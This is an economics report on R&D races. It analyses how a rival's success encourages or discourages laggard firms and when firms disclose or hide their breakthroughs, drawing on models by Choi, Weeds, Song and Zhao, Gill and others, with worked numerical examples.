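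Science offers a rare direct measurement of the reward left for the team that finishes second. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used a public database of protein structures to identify teams racing towards the same discovery. The losing teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. According to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*, there were more than 1,600 such races, and the losing teams' papers received 21 percent fewer citations and were almost 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. If citations were the whole reward, the surviving share would be about 0.79. This is probably too high for a laggard as this report uses the term, because many of the losing teams had nearly finished when their rivals published. A team that starts the hard part only after the rival's paper would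 finish much later.

The laggard may also be able to make a better product. Antidepressants compete partly on how well patients tolerate them, so a later drug can win patients by being easier to tolerate. If a later drug displaces the first, as Roche's KRAS drug might, the surviving share may be close to 1, and the leader's head start is worth only the sales it made before then.

Finally, some buyers may prefer not to depend on one supplier. A hospital that fears shortages or a manufacturer that fears price increases may reserve part of its orders for a second source, even if that source's product is no better. This would keep the surviving share above some minimum for the first laggard to finish, though perhaps not for the next one.

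The running cost should include what the laggard's team could earn elsewhere. In Akcigit and Liu (2013), *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, firms can abandon a risky line of research for a safer one with a smaller prize. Suppose a laggard's team costs 10 a year and could earn a net 8 a year on another project. The surviving share of the prize below which it should stop then rises from 0.20 to 0.36. At a net 12 a year, it rises to 0.44, and the laggard should leave even though 40 percent of the prize remains. Novartis gave this kind of reason for dropping its KRAS drug.

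### Crowding among encouraged laggards

A public success encourages every laggard that hears of it. Suppose that m of them now race for the one prize that is left, each at the rate λ, and that the first to finish takes all of it. Each nets λsV − c a year for as long as this second race lasts, which is 1/(mλ) years on average. Each can therefore expect

(λsV − c)/(mλ).

With 40 left to win, a lone laggard expects 20, two expect 10 each, three expect about 6.7 each and four expect 5 each.

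A firm that is already working has no reason to leave just because the race is crowded. However many rivals it has, it still earns more than it spends in each year that the race continues, though the race is likely to be shorter. But a firm that has dismissed its team or sold its equipment has to pay to restart, and it can recover that payment only from what it expects to win. If restarting costs 10, one firm would come out 10 ahead, two would break even, and three would each lose about 3.3, so there is room for only two.

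The laggards may not know how many others are restarting. If three of them hear the news on the same day and each expects only one competitor, all three will pay to restart. So a signal can be correct about feasibility and still leave the firms that act on it worse off. A more striking success makes this more likely because it will persuade more firms to restart.

Even without such mistakes, the second firm adds nothing to the laggards' combined earnings. Two firms together expect 20, the same as one firm alone, but they pay the restart cost twice. Customers may still benefit, since the second product arrives after one year on average instead of two. *Distributional Competition* (2026) identifies the same gap in winner-take-all patent races, where a firm values winning the full prize but society gains only from getting the discovery sooner than the firm's rivals would have made it.

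In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) find that protein structures with more scientific potential attract more competition, and that scientists complete them faster and less well. These patterns are weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the protein structure database began in 1971. They measure a problem's potential before anyone has solved it, so their finding concerns competition in general and not the reaction to a rival's success. But a success that makes a problem look more promising could plausibly have similar effects.

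### Separating the signal from the method

So far, the laggard has learned only that the rival succeeded. Often it also learns how, from a publication, a patent, the product itself or a former employee of the leader. This is method spillover. It changes the laggard's actual chance of success or the cost of its work, so the condition for continuing becomes

p′λ′sV > c′,

where λ′ is the new success rate and c′ is the new running cost. If the cost stays the same, the return on work changes by a factor of (p′/p) × (λ′/λ) × s. The first term is the feasibility signal, the second is the method spillover and the third is the lost-prize effect.

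The feasibility signal is a change in what the laggard believes about the approaches it already has. In the earlier example where firms were unsure how fast an approach works, a rival's success doubled the laggard's estimate of its own success rate. This increase was part of the signal because the laggard's methods and actual prospects had not changed. A spillover would have improved both, even if the laggard had already known its success rate.

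For the laggard that started with a belief of 0.60 and has a surviving share of 0.40, news of the success alone lowers the yearly return from 30 to 20. If the laggard also learns a technique that doubles its success rate to 1 a year, its return rises to 40, and it may well expand its programme. An observer who overlooks the technique has to attribute the whole increase from 30 to 40 to the news. Because 60 percent of the prize is gone, the observer would have to conclude that the laggard's belief more than tripled, from 0.30 to 1, when it actually rose from 0.60 to 1.

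The mistake matters because the signal and the spillover have different limits. A firm already certain of feasibility can't become more confident, but it can still learn a better method. In the case where only 15 percent of the prize survived, every laggard quit because too little was left to justify continuing, even with feasibility certain. If they had also learned how to double their success rate, they would have earned 15 a year at a cost of 10, so they would have continued.

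Spillovers also allow more followers to restart. With the success rate doubled and 40 left to win, a lone laggard would expect to gain 30 instead of 20, so three firms instead of two could afford the restart cost of 10 each. Halving the running cost would have the same effect. Using a more detailed model, Smrkolj and Wagener (2017) find in *Research among Copycats* that larger spillovers may make a new market more likely to become competitive.

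Timing can help distinguish the two effects. A laggard that recommits on the day of an announcement, before the leader has released any details, is probably responding to the news that the problem can be solved. If it recommits only after studying the leader's patent or taking the product apart, the method probably mattered too. The rush into superconductivity after IBM's breakthrough is hard to classify this way, because researchers who entered the field after reading IBM's results could have learned both that the problem was solvable and which materials to try.

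## Weighing the two effects when the rival has passed only a first stage

When a rival has finished only part of the work, a laggard that catches up in time can still take the whole prize, but its chance of doing so has fallen. The size of the drop depends on how long the leader still needs to finish. Choi built his 1991 model for this situation.

### Choi's race in two stages

*Dynamic R&D Competition under Information Asymmetry* (Sarıkaya, 2011) models two firms competing for a winner-take-all prize. Each has to complete two stages in order, and completing the first earns nothing in itself. A firm pays the same running cost in both stages for as long as it works. Both firms know the hazard rate of the second stage, but not whether the first stage is feasible. The first stage's hazard rate is either zero or some positive number, and the firms share a belief about which it is. Each firm sees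 the other's progress, so when one completes the first stage, both know that it is feasible.

In Choi's superconductivity example, the first stage is IBM's discovery of a substance that superconducts at −397 °F. Many had thought science could go no further, but that temperature was still far too cold for practical applications. The goal was superconductivity at room temperature.

If the firms knew from the start that the first stage was feasible, seeing a rival complete it discourages the laggard, as in the older models. If they were unsure, Sarıkaya reports, the laggard stays in the race longer instead of giving up at once. According to Choi's abstract, whether the rival's success encourages or discourages the laggard overall depends on the relative size of the two effects.

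Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* gives a stronger reading, in which the follower speeds up instead of dropping out. That can't be literally true of the model Sarıkaya describes, where every firm spends at a fixed rate and can only stay or leave. A numerical example helps answer the separate question of whether a laggard would speed up if it could.

### A worked example

This example follows the spirit of Choi's model but is not his calculation. The first stage has a hazard rate λ of 0.5 a year if it is feasible and 0 otherwise. The second stage has a known hazard rate μ of 0.5 a year. The prize V is 100, each firm pays 4 a year while it works, firms don't discount the future, and a firm that leaves can't return.

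It is easiest to start at the end. If both firms have reached the second stage, each can expect to gain μV − c = 46 a year, and the race lasts one more year on average because they succeed at a combined rate of 1 a year. A tie is therefore worth

(μV − c)/(2μ) = 46

to each firm.

Now suppose that only the leader has reached the second stage. The laggard can catch up, which would bring it a position worth 46, or the leader can win first and leave it with nothing. Its position is worth

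(λ × 46 − c)/(λ + μ) = (23 − 4)/1 = 19.

The leader can win the prize outright or see the laggard draw level, so its position is worth

(μV + λ × 46 − c)/(λ + μ) = (50 + 23 − 4)/1 = 69.

Before either firm has completed the first stage, each is equally likely to become the leader or the laggard. If a firm believes with probability p that the stage is feasible, staying in the race brings it pλ(69 + 19), or 44p, a year before its running cost. Once its rival has become the leader, staying brings it λ × 46, or 23, a year. The leader's success therefore encourages the laggard if 23 is more than 44p, that is, if the laggard's earlier belief p was below 46/88, or about 0.52.

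That threshold is close to one half because the laggard's chance of winning is one quarter after the rival's success, and was at most half the probability of feasibility before it. The leader and the laggard will together collect the whole prize, less what they spend, and a laggard that draws level can expect half of it. If the first stage is certainly feasible, the rival's success cuts the laggard's chance from one half to one quarter. But a laggard that put feasibility at 0.3 had only a 15 percent chance before, even if both firms were prepared to work forever, and now has 25 percent.

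The size of the encouragement depends on how it is measured. The table compares the value of the laggard's position, its yearly return from staying in the race, and what it would gain by completing the first stage immediately, which shows how much it would pay for speed.

| | Value of position | Yearly return from staying | Gain from finishing the stage at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the success, belief 0.5 | 13.4 | 22 | 16.5 |
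| Before the success, belief 0.7 | 23.0 | 30.8 | 21.5 |
| Before the success, belief 1 | 40 | 44 | 29 |
| After the leader's success | 19 | 23 | 27 |

The values before the success include the firm's option to give up, which it would use when its belief that the stage is feasible fell to about 0.09. Starting from a belief of 0.5, that would take 2.3 years without a success by either firm. The firm gains from speed only if the stage is feasible. At a belief of 0.5, finishing at once would then raise the value of its position from 36 to 69, so the expected gain is half of that difference, or 16.5.

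When the rival succeeds, all three figures fall for a firm that had no doubts and rise for one whose belief started at 0.5. A firm that started at 0.7 is worse off and gets a lower return from staying, but it would pay more for speed than before. In this example, the success raises the value of speed for any laggard whose belief was below 0.92. This partly supports Hussain's reading, because a laggard can have good reason to hurry even when the news has left it worse off. As in the one-stage race, the laggard no longer has a date at which it would give up.

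Speed matters most when the firms are level. Finishing immediately would gain each tied firm 54, the leader 31 and the laggard 27. Sarıkaya reports that Grossman and Shapiro found the same ranking in a race with two equally difficult stages of known feasibility. Competition is fiercest after both firms reach the second stage, and when one firm is ahead, it invests more than the other. In Sarıkaya's own simulations, if the firms differ in research ability, the more capable one invests more even when it is behind. So a laggard's increased effort may reflect its ability as well as what it has learned.

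Choi assumes that the second stage is certain to be feasible, which favors the laggard. IBM's material, for example, did not prove that anything could superconduct at room temperature. If the second stage is equally doubtful for both firms and running costs are negligible, every value in the example shrinks by the same proportion, and the break-even belief stays at one half. With running costs, though, the laggard's expected payoff may be too small to justify continuing, even after an encouraging success by the rival.

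The other extreme is a race in which nobody doubts that every stage is feasible. Hussain's example is the contest that Eli Lilly organised in the 1970s to make human insulin with recombinant DNA. The participants thought all four stages were feasible and were unsure only of the timing. A team that completed one stage would therefore have shown its rivals little more than that they were behind.

### When the leader has almost finished

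Now raise μ from 0.5 to 5 a year, so that the second stage takes about ten weeks on average instead of two years. A tie is worth 49.6, slightly more than before, because the firms spend less on the final stage. But the laggard's position is now worth

(0.5 × 49.6 − 4)/(0.5 + 5) ≈ 3.8,

and the leader's about 94.7. The laggard has only one chance in eleven of completing the first stage before the leader wins, and one in twenty-two of taking the prize.

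The success raises the yearly return from staying if the belief is below 49.6/98.5, or about 0.50, which is almost the same threshold as before. While the race continues, the laggard still earns far more per year than its running cost of 4, so it has no reason to stop. But the race will probably be over in about two months.

This matters when continuing requires an upfront payment. Suppose the laggard needs new equipment costing 10. With a belief of 0.5, it would have bought the equipment just before the leader's success, when its position was worth about 15.8. Just after the success, it should not buy the equipment, even though it now knows that the first stage can be passed. If μ had been 0.5, the same success would have left its position worth 19, and it would have made the purchase.

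The laggard's position falls below 10 when the leader needs less than about eight months on average to finish the second stage. A laggard should therefore compare the time the leader still needs with the time it would take to catch up. A demonstration that settles a long-standing doubt may encourage rivals if years of development remain, but drive them out if the leader is about to sell the product. In 2019, Amgen's KRAS drug was still far enough from approval for Mirati to use what it had learned.

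A laggard that can't catch up by the leader's route may try another. Sarıkaya describes a model by Park in which a follower can replace the two stages with a single, riskier step. When the firms are at different stages, the leader carries on with the second stage and the follower tries the riskier step. A laggard that abandons the leader's approach after a breakthrough may therefore still be in the race.

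### Why research sometimes comes in waves

The feasibility signal in Choi's model is one possible explanation for why some fields see little activity for years and then a rush. In the example above, suppose that one firm is working on the first stage and that outsiders with a belief of 0.2 can each join for a start-up cost of 10. With μ at 0.5, joining before any success would give an outsider a position worth only 1.9, so none joins. Once the working firm completes the first stage, a lone newcomer's position is worth 19. Each newcomer's position is worth about 13.5 if two join, 10.4 if three join and 8.4 if four join, so three firms would enter. If μ were 5, no outsider would join even after the first stage was completed.

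But a rush does not prove that anyone has changed their mind about feasibility. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) presents its model as an alternative to Choi's account. In the model, two firms know the hazard rate of their research from the start, but the value of the patent fluctuates. Starting research is irreversible, so a firm may wait even when starting would already be profitable on average, because the patent could become much more valuable or nearly worthless in the meantime. Economists call this ability to wait a real option, by analogy with the right to buy a share later at a fixed price.

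A rival that starts work makes waiting less valuable, since it may make the discovery while the other firm is still waiting. In Weeds's numerical example, research costs 1 to start and 0.4 a year to run, and an active firm takes five years on average to make the discovery. At a 5 percent interest rate, a single firm's research would break even at a patent value of 3.25. If the value is highly volatile, a firm without rivals waits until it reaches 8.1, while a firm whose rival is already working starts at 6.5.

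Each firm can foresee this reaction. Once the patent is worth more than 6.5, the first firm to start gains no lead, because the other will follow immediately. It only decides when the race begins, and both firms would rather begin later. So they wait until the patent is worth 10.6, then start together. An outsider would see a long lull and then a sudden burst of research, although neither firm had learned anything about how hard the problem was.

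This result depends on the volatility of the prize. When Weeds halves the volatility, the follower waits for a patent value of 5.25, slightly more than the 5.20 a lone firm would require. The threat of losing the patent makes both waiting and research less attractive, and these effects nearly cancel. One firm starts at 3.48 and the other follows later, so there is no burst. Even with high volatility, the firms could start one after the other. Weeds expects them to start together because both do better that way. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that real firms would coordinate this way.

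Because Weeds's model has only two firms, it can explain a wave of only two. In the 1999 version, she suggests that with more firms, each one that starts research might prompt the next, producing a cascade. In a revised version, Weeds (2000) is more cautious, noting that behaviour with three or more firms is harder to work out. She describes the burst of research as similar to the one in Choi's model but with different causes.

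### Telling the explanations apart

The timing of a rush can help distinguish Weeds's account from Choi's. In Weeds's account, firms rush when the prize becomes more valuable or a rival starts work, even if nobody has produced a result. In Choi's, they rush after a rival produces a result, even if that rival has been working openly for years and the prize is worth no more than before.

A result could also hurry rivals for Weeds's reason, by bringing the leader closer to the patent. But her formula suggests that a large advance would do the opposite. If the leader's success rate rises from 0.2 to 1 a year in her high-volatility example, an idle rival should wait for a patent value of about 10.1 instead of 6.5 before starting, because the leader will probably win first. A rush straight after a major breakthrough is therefore better evidence of learning than a rush after a rival opens a laboratory.

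The most useful evidence would come from researchers who use the leader's approach but do not compete for the same prize. Suppose a company completes the first stage of a new battery, and other companies could use the same chemistry for medical implants under separate patents. The battery company's progress takes nothing from them, so Weeds's explanation gives them no reason to hurry. If they start work anyway, and neither the value of their market nor their access to the method has changed, they have probably learned that the chemistry works. If only the battery company's direct rivals start, and they never doubted the chemistry, Weeds's explanation fits better.

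Evidence from the lull also helps distinguish the two explanations. Choi's requires firms to have doubted that the project was feasible, so one would expect a history of failed attempts and of firms that had given up. Under Weeds's explanation, firms thought the project feasible and already profitable on average, but held back. Internal budgets or project reviews could show which explanation is right, although outsiders seldom see them.

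A success that turns out to be false provides another test. In 1989 two scientists at the University of Utah announced that they had produced energy by nuclear fusion at room temperature. Hussain recounts that they had not verified their experiment, because they feared that a rival team would announce first. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the result, most failed, and research tapered off to a low level. We would expect this if the announcement had raised belief in feasibility and the failures had lowered it again. In Weeds's model the hazard rate is known, so failed replications would change nothing.

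Cold fusion still supports Choi's argument less than it seems to. Many of the laboratories were checking a claim, which is much cheaper than committing to a research programme. Weeds also assumes that firms can't abandon their research once they have started, so her model isn't meant to explain how a wave ends. The case does show that a reported success can set off a rush by changing beliefs alone, since there was no working method to copy.

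Firms may also cluster because they make each other more productive. In Leung and Kwok's model of a race between an established firm and an entrant, the leader's success rate can change when the follower joins. Weeds's model leaves out such spillovers, but she points out that they would give firms another reason to wait, since each could benefit from research that the other pays for. If spillovers cause a wave, the firms that were already working should progress faster as others arrive. A change of belief about feasibility or a fear of losing the patent would not by itself make their existing methods work better.

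## Allowing for firms that hide their successes

The examples so far assume that a laggard sees its rival succeed. But a leader that can hide its success may prefer to do so, because publishing it could encourage a rival that was about to give up.

In the two-stage example, a leader's position after completing the first stage is worth 69 if its rival keeps working. If the rival quits, the leader finishes alone in two years on average, and its position is worth 100 − 8 = 92. Suppose the rival is close to quitting when the leader succeeds. News of the success would keep the rival in the race, so the leader gains 23 by hiding it.

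To hide a success, a firm may also have to leave it unused. If the leader could already sell a product based on the first stage, rivals who saw the product would know that the stage can be passed. On these figures, the leader would give up sales worth as much as 23 to keep rivals from learning this. Economists call leaving a working innovation unused "shelving", and Choi offers his model as a possible explanation. There are simpler explanations, such as that the innovation would compete with the firm's own older product, so an unused invention is not in itself evidence that its owner feared encouraging rivals.

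The leader has the strongest motive to hide a success when its rival is close to quitting. A rival that would persist for years anyway may well find the solution itself while the leader waits. *Strategic R and D success announcements* (Bag and Dasgupta, 1995) studies a two-stage race in which both the firms' types and feasibility are uncertain. In its model, a firm announces a first-stage success that comes early enough and hides a later one.

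### Disclosing, withholding and quitting

Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, find the same order and work out when a firm switches from one to the other. In their model, two firms initially believe that the first stage is feasible with probability α. If it is, each firm completes it at rate H; otherwise, neither can. Work on the first stage costs c a year. The second stage has a known success rate μ and costs nothing. A firm that quits can't return, and its rival doesn't see it leave.

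Unlike in Choi's race, the first stage has its own reward, p₁, which a firm claims by disclosing its solution, for instance in a patent. But the rival can then use the solution too, so both firms start the second stage on equal terms, and each has an even chance of winning the final reward, p₂. A firm that withholds its solution can work on the second stage alone, but it risks the rival also solving the first stage, in which case each firm can expect only half of the total reward.

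In Song and Zhao's numerical example, α = 0.8, H = 1, μ = 0.5, c = 0.8, p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0.2. We can take the unit of time to be a year. If a firm solves the first stage before its rival, it gets p₁ + p₂/2 = 1.1 by disclosing. By withholding, it gets 1.2 if the rival never catches up and an expected 0.6 if the rival does. Withholding is therefore better if the rival has less than a one-in-six chance of catching up.

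That chance depends on how much longer the rival will keep trying. In this example, a firm that has found nothing quits after about fifteen weeks. At the start of the race, the rival has a 24 percent chance of catching up, so a firm that succeeded then would disclose its success. After about five weeks, the chance has fallen to one in six. From then on, a firm that succeeds says nothing and waits for its rival to quit.

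The period in which firms hide their successes lasts

t₂ − t₁ = ln[H(p₁ + p₂) / (Hp₁ − μp₂)] / (H + μ),

where t₁ is the date at which they stop disclosing and t₂ the date at which they quit. Here it is about ten weeks. Its length does not depend on the running cost, provided that firms would persist for longer than that. If c falls from 0.8 to 0.2, firms persist for about eighteen months, but they still hide successes only in the last ten weeks. When someone solves the first stage, the first firm to do so discloses it about 98 percent of the time at the lower cost and only 42 percent of the time at the higher one. Secrecy is therefore more common where research is expensive and firms give up quickly.

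The formula also requires Hp₁ to be greater than μp₂. Otherwise, the first-stage reward is too small for disclosure to be worthwhile at any date. In the example, that happens once the final reward reaches 2, twice the first-stage reward. By the same comparison, a firm in Choi's race would always hide its success if it could.

In Choi's model, the laggard is encouraged because it automatically learns that its rival has succeeded. In Song and Zhao's model, the laggard learns this only if the success comes early. The leader withholds the news when the laggard is about to quit, which is when the laggard would gain the most from it. The laggard may then quit because it doubts that the stage can be passed, even though its rival has passed it.

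Song and Zhao overstate their disagreement with Choi when they say he found that a success always benefits the rival, since his abstract describes two opposing effects. Their claim that a late success never affects the rival's payoff also seems too strong. A firm that solves the first stage after its rival has secretly done so can expect half of the reward instead of all of it, so it suffers the lost-prize effect without receiving the feasibility signal.

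The result that firms disclose first and withhold later depends on the first-stage reward staying the same. Song and Zhao contrast their model with one by Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, in which a solution becomes more valuable the longer its discoverer works on it. In that model, researchers withhold a new solution at first and disclose it once it has matured.

### When one firm is likelier to succeed than two

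A rival's silence should discourage a firm less if the firm knows the rival may be hiding a success. In Song and Zhao's example, a firm that has found nothing after fifteen weeks puts the chance that the first stage is feasible at 73 percent. If it could see that its rival had also found nothing, it would put the chance at 69 percent.

But the firm may also be too late. If the stage is feasible, there is a 17 percent chance that the rival has already solved it in secret, which would halve the firm's expected earnings.

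Which effect is stronger depends on whether the firm would continue if it knew that its rival had secretly succeeded. It would then be certain that the problem can be solved but could expect only half the reward, so its return would be H(p₁ + p₂)/2, or 0.6 a year in the example. The possibility of a hidden success is a reason to stay if the running cost is below this return, and a reason to leave if it is above.

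Song and Zhao show that, when the cost is higher, two competing firms are less likely to solve the first stage than one firm working alone. At a cost of 0.8, a lone firm works for 0.69 years before quitting. Two competitors each quit after 0.29 years, for a combined 0.59 years of work. The chance that anyone solves the stage is 40 percent with one firm and 36 percent with two.

At a cost of 0.2, competition does slightly better. Two firms do 3.07 years of work in total and a lone firm does 3.00, so the chance of solving the stage is 76.3 percent with two firms and 76.0 percent with one. One firm can be better than two only if the firms begin with a belief above one half. With a lower belief, no firm would start at a cost high enough to favour the single firm.

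Song and Zhao suggest that a defence ministry with a crucial project might therefore do better to assign it privately to one firm than to invite several to compete. They consider only whether the problem gets solved, not how soon. In the high-cost example, the lone firm may need 36 weeks to do what two firms attempt in 15. The firms in the model are also identical, whereas a real ministry would have to pick one as capable as those it turned away.

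### Announcing a success to deter rivals

A leader may instead want its rivals to know how far it has got. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) studies a leader that has reached an intermediate result and a follower that has not. Only the leader knows how promising its result is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It decides whether to pay for development and whether to publish the result. The follower then gets a result of its own and decides whether to continue. It can't see whether the leader is investing, but a published result signals that the leader is committed, because a leader that planned to abandon the project would have no reason to pay even the small cost of publishing.

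Suppose development costs 0.4 and a firm with a result of x can expect a product worth (1 + x)/2. If both firms finish, competition leaves each with 60 percent of its product's value. A follower with a result of 0.2 then expects a product worth 0.6, of which it would keep 0.36, less than the cost of development. It quits if it knows the leader is going ahead, but it would continue if it thought the leader had given up.

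Publishing also helps the follower, which can use part of what the leader has found. Suppose this closes a fifth of the gap between their results. If the leader publishes a result of 0.5, the follower's result rises from 0.2 to 0.26, and it still quits. If the leader publishes a result of 0.9, the follower's result rises to 0.34, just enough for it to continue. A leader might therefore publish a good result but keep an excellent one secret.

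Gill finds this pattern when competition is weak, development costs are moderate and the follower can learn a fair amount from what the leader publishes. When costs are low and competition is not too strong, the leader can't drive the follower out by publishing, so the leader stays silent. When competition is strong and costs are moderate, the follower assumes that the leader is investing even if it publishes nothing, so publishing would only help the follower. When costs are high and competition is not too weak, the leader may publish whenever it invests, because the follower will quit even if it learns a lot.

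In Kocourek's (2021) *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, a firm has an incentive to reveal a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival has not already revealed one. The cost condition is consistent with Gill's reasoning, since a rival whose research is cheap has less reason to leave the race.

Gill suggests that Boeing may have been trying to deter rivals in this way. In December 2002 it announced the concept of a new mid-sized aircraft, which it planned to put into service in 2008. A month later it designated the project the 7E7 and described this as a sign of its commitment. Boeing may also have announced early to win customers, since airlines order aircraft years in advance.

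Deterrence is easier in Gill's model than in many real races because his firms never doubt that development will produce something, and they learn nothing about their own prospects from a rival's result. The leader can therefore announce its progress without sending a feasibility signal. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) includes that signal. In its model, a leader with a new technology and a pending patent application can announce the application without revealing any technical details. The follower then decides whether to pay for its own research.

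An announcement of the leader's success reduces what the follower gains by developing the technology but raises its chance of succeeding. In Angenendt and Ganglmair's illustration of their model, a follower that develops the technology gains 2 if the leader does not have it, but only 0.375, its expected saving in licence fees, if the leader does. The follower's chance of success starts at 50 percent. How much it rises depends on the correlation between the two firms' prospects, which ranges from 0 for unrelated projects to 1 for projects that succeed or fail together.

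The table shows the follower's expected gain from research that costs 0.33. The pre-announcement figures are based on the follower believing there is a 50% chance that the leader has the technology.

| Correlation | Follower's chance of success after the announcement | Expected gain before the announcement | Expected gain after it | Effect on the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.23 | Drops its research |
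| 0.7 | 85% | 0.31 | 0.32 | Does no research either way |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.23 | 0.36 | Starts research |

When the correlation is high, the follower is reluctant to start without news. Its overall chance of success is still 50 percent, but it would succeed mostly when the leader had succeeded too, and success is then worth little. The announcement removes the risk that both firms fail, which is just enough to make the research worthwhile.

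A leader in this position should therefore keep quiet if its rival is working on nearly the same thing, and announce if the rival's approach is different. It also has to consider the effect on current sales. If firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a follower that knows it faces a stronger leader tends to produce less, which helps the leader. If they compete on price, the follower tends to cut its prices, which hurts the leader.

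To test these predictions, Angenendt and Ganglmair collected 1,797 American press releases from 2015 to 2021 in which firms announced pending patents. Industries whose firms sold more similar products were less likely to have any such announcement, as one would expect if similar firms feared encouraging each other. The evidence is indirect, since product similarity is only a proxy for correlated research and also indicates how closely firms compete. The press releases also do not show whether any rival changed its plans. Industries with more very small firms were more likely to have announcements, so some were probably meant for investors.

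### Large prizes and protected secrets

In Song and Zhao's model, a leader hides a late success because disclosing it would keep a discouraged rival in the race. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) describes a motive for secrecy that remains even if nobody doubts that the problem can be solved. Two firms race to develop a product, and each can use an existing technology or spend time looking for a faster one, as some makers of COVID-19 vaccines used established viral vectors while others worked on messenger RNA. A firm that finds the faster technology can patent it and offer its rival a licence, or keep it secret and use it alone.

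With a licence, both firms work faster, and the discoverer collects a fee. But the patent reveals that the discoverer is ahead. A rival that knows this may be better off abandoning its search and developing the product at once with the old technology, and having this alternative means it will pay less for a licence. If the discoverer says nothing, the rival may keep wasting time looking for a technology the discoverer already has.

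A firm that keeps a discovery secret risks its rival finding the technology too and patenting it first. Some patent laws offer a prior-use defence, which lets a firm keep using a technology that it developed independently before someone else patented it. A stronger defence makes it safer to keep a discovery secret.

Suppose that the old technology takes five years on average to produce the product, the new one takes one year, and finding the new one takes two and a half. Each firm pays 4 a year, the prior-use defence always works, and the rival keeps searching and will patent the new technology if it finds it. With a prize of 100, the discoverer's position is worth 82.7 if it patents and licenses the technology and 82.3 if it keeps the technology secret. With a prize of 200, secrecy becomes slightly better, at 168 compared with 166 for patenting. If the defence worked only half the time,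 secrecy with the larger prize would be worth about 158, and the firm would patent instead.

The size of the prize matters because a licence benefits the firms jointly in two ways. It gives the rival a better chance of winning, and it shortens the race, which saves running costs. The discoverer recovers part of that saving through the fee, but the saving does not grow with the prize. When the prize doubles in this example, the value of an equal place in the race rises from 48 to 98, while the fee rises from 34.7 to 68, slightly less than double. The discoverer therefore has more to lose by letting its rival draw level, and the fee does not fully make up for it.

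Kim and Poggi show that both firms always hide the new technology if the prize is large enough and the prior-use defence strong enough, at least when the technology is fast to use but slow to find. At somewhat lower values, they expect firms to patent some discoveries and hide others. Firms need a large enough reward to do the research, but raising it too far can slow innovation because each firm then has to make the same discovery separately.

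A firm may keep a success secret to hide how close it is to winning, which its rivals would find useful to know even if they never doubted the problem could be solved. So an observer can't conclude from the firm's secrecy that its rivals had such doubts.

### Contests that hide successes on purpose

Sometimes a third party decides what competitors learn about each other. When Netflix offered $1 million in 2006 for a 10 percent improvement in its film recommendations, it tested the entries on data hidden from the contestants. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) ask what the organiser of such a contest should reveal and how it should divide the prize. The organiser needs only one success, and nobody knows at the start whether success is possible.

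The obvious design is a public winner-take-all contest, in which the organiser announces the first success at once and gives the winner the whole prize. Halac and colleagues find that a hidden equal-sharing contest can work better. In this design, the organiser says nothing until the deadline, then divides the prize equally among everyone who has succeeded. Sharing the prize would seem to weaken the incentive to work, as would leaving contestants to wonder whether someone has already won, and the paper confirms that either change on its own makes the contest no better, and sometimes worse.

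The two firms in the earlier example have a prize of 100, a hazard rate of 0.5, a running cost of 15 a year and a starting belief of 0.5. In a public winner-take-all contest, they quit after about ten months, when their belief has fallen to 0.3.

In the hidden contest, a contestant that has found nothing after ten months knows only about its own failure, so it still puts the chance that the problem is solvable at about 0.40. If its rival has also failed, another year of work brings in an expected 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15, which just covers the cost. If its rival has secretly succeeded, the problem is certainly solvable, and another year brings in an expected 0.5 × 50 = 25, even with the prize shared. The contestant doesn't know which case it is in, but it continues because working is at least as good as quitting in both.

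Both contestants now work for slightly more than twelve months, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds rises from 29 to 32 percent. The organiser benefits from the extra work only when both contestants have failed so far, which is when they would have become discouraged and quit in a public contest.

If the organiser hid successes but gave the whole prize to the first contestant to succeed, this benefit would disappear. A contestant would be paid only if its rival had not yet succeeded, so it would have to judge its prospects as if the rival had failed, and it would risk working for nothing. If the organiser shared the prize but announced every success, contestants would have a reason to continue after someone had succeeded, when the organiser no longer needed their work.

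With two contestants, the hidden equal-sharing contest is better when λw/2 is greater than c, where w is the prize, as in Song and Zhao's model. In other words, a contestant that knows the problem can be solved must be willing to work for half the prize. Suppose instead that the cost is 30 and the contestants start with a belief of 0.8. Half the prize is worth only 25 a year, which is less than the cost, and hiding successes lowers the chance of a solution from 50 to 45 percent.

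With N contestants, hiding successes is certain to be better if λw/N exceeds c, which means that a contestant would keep working even if it knew that all the others had succeeded. If there are too many contestants to meet this condition, the organiser can stay silent until a certain number have succeeded and then announce it. In the example with a cost of 15, that number is three, because a third of the prize is worth 16.7 a year to a contestant, while a quarter is worth only 12.5. Halac and colleagues prove that this rule, combined with equal sharing, is the best among contests that never give an earlier success a smaller share than a later one.

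Their result depends on contestants learning from each other's failures. If everyone knew that the problem could be solved, or if the contestants' approaches had nothing in common, hiding successes would not keep anyone more optimistic, and the public winner-take-all contest would be best.

The organiser also has to consider whether contestants would reveal their successes. If λw/N exceeds c, they have no reason to, because the news would encourage the others to keep working, and each further success would reduce the first winner's share.

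A hidden contest wastes some effort, since contestants may keep working after one of them has solved the problem. A government that took this waste into account would prefer a hidden contest only if the innovation were worth much more than the prize it could afford. Halac and colleagues suggest that this may be true of some medical and scientific discoveries.

### When failures are hidden too

A laggard that sees no announcement may be facing a rival that has secretly found a fatal flaw. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) studies firms that compete to be first to invest in a project while watching for signs that it is bad. A firm that finds a flaw drops out, and its rivals may or may not learn why.

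Suppose a project has a 40 percent chance of being good and, if it is bad, each of two firms has a 50 percent chance of having found a flaw by now. If firms always publish their failures, a firm that has found no flaw and heard of none can put the chance that the project is good at 73 percent. If firms keep failures secret, it can rely only on its own search, and the chance is 57 percent.

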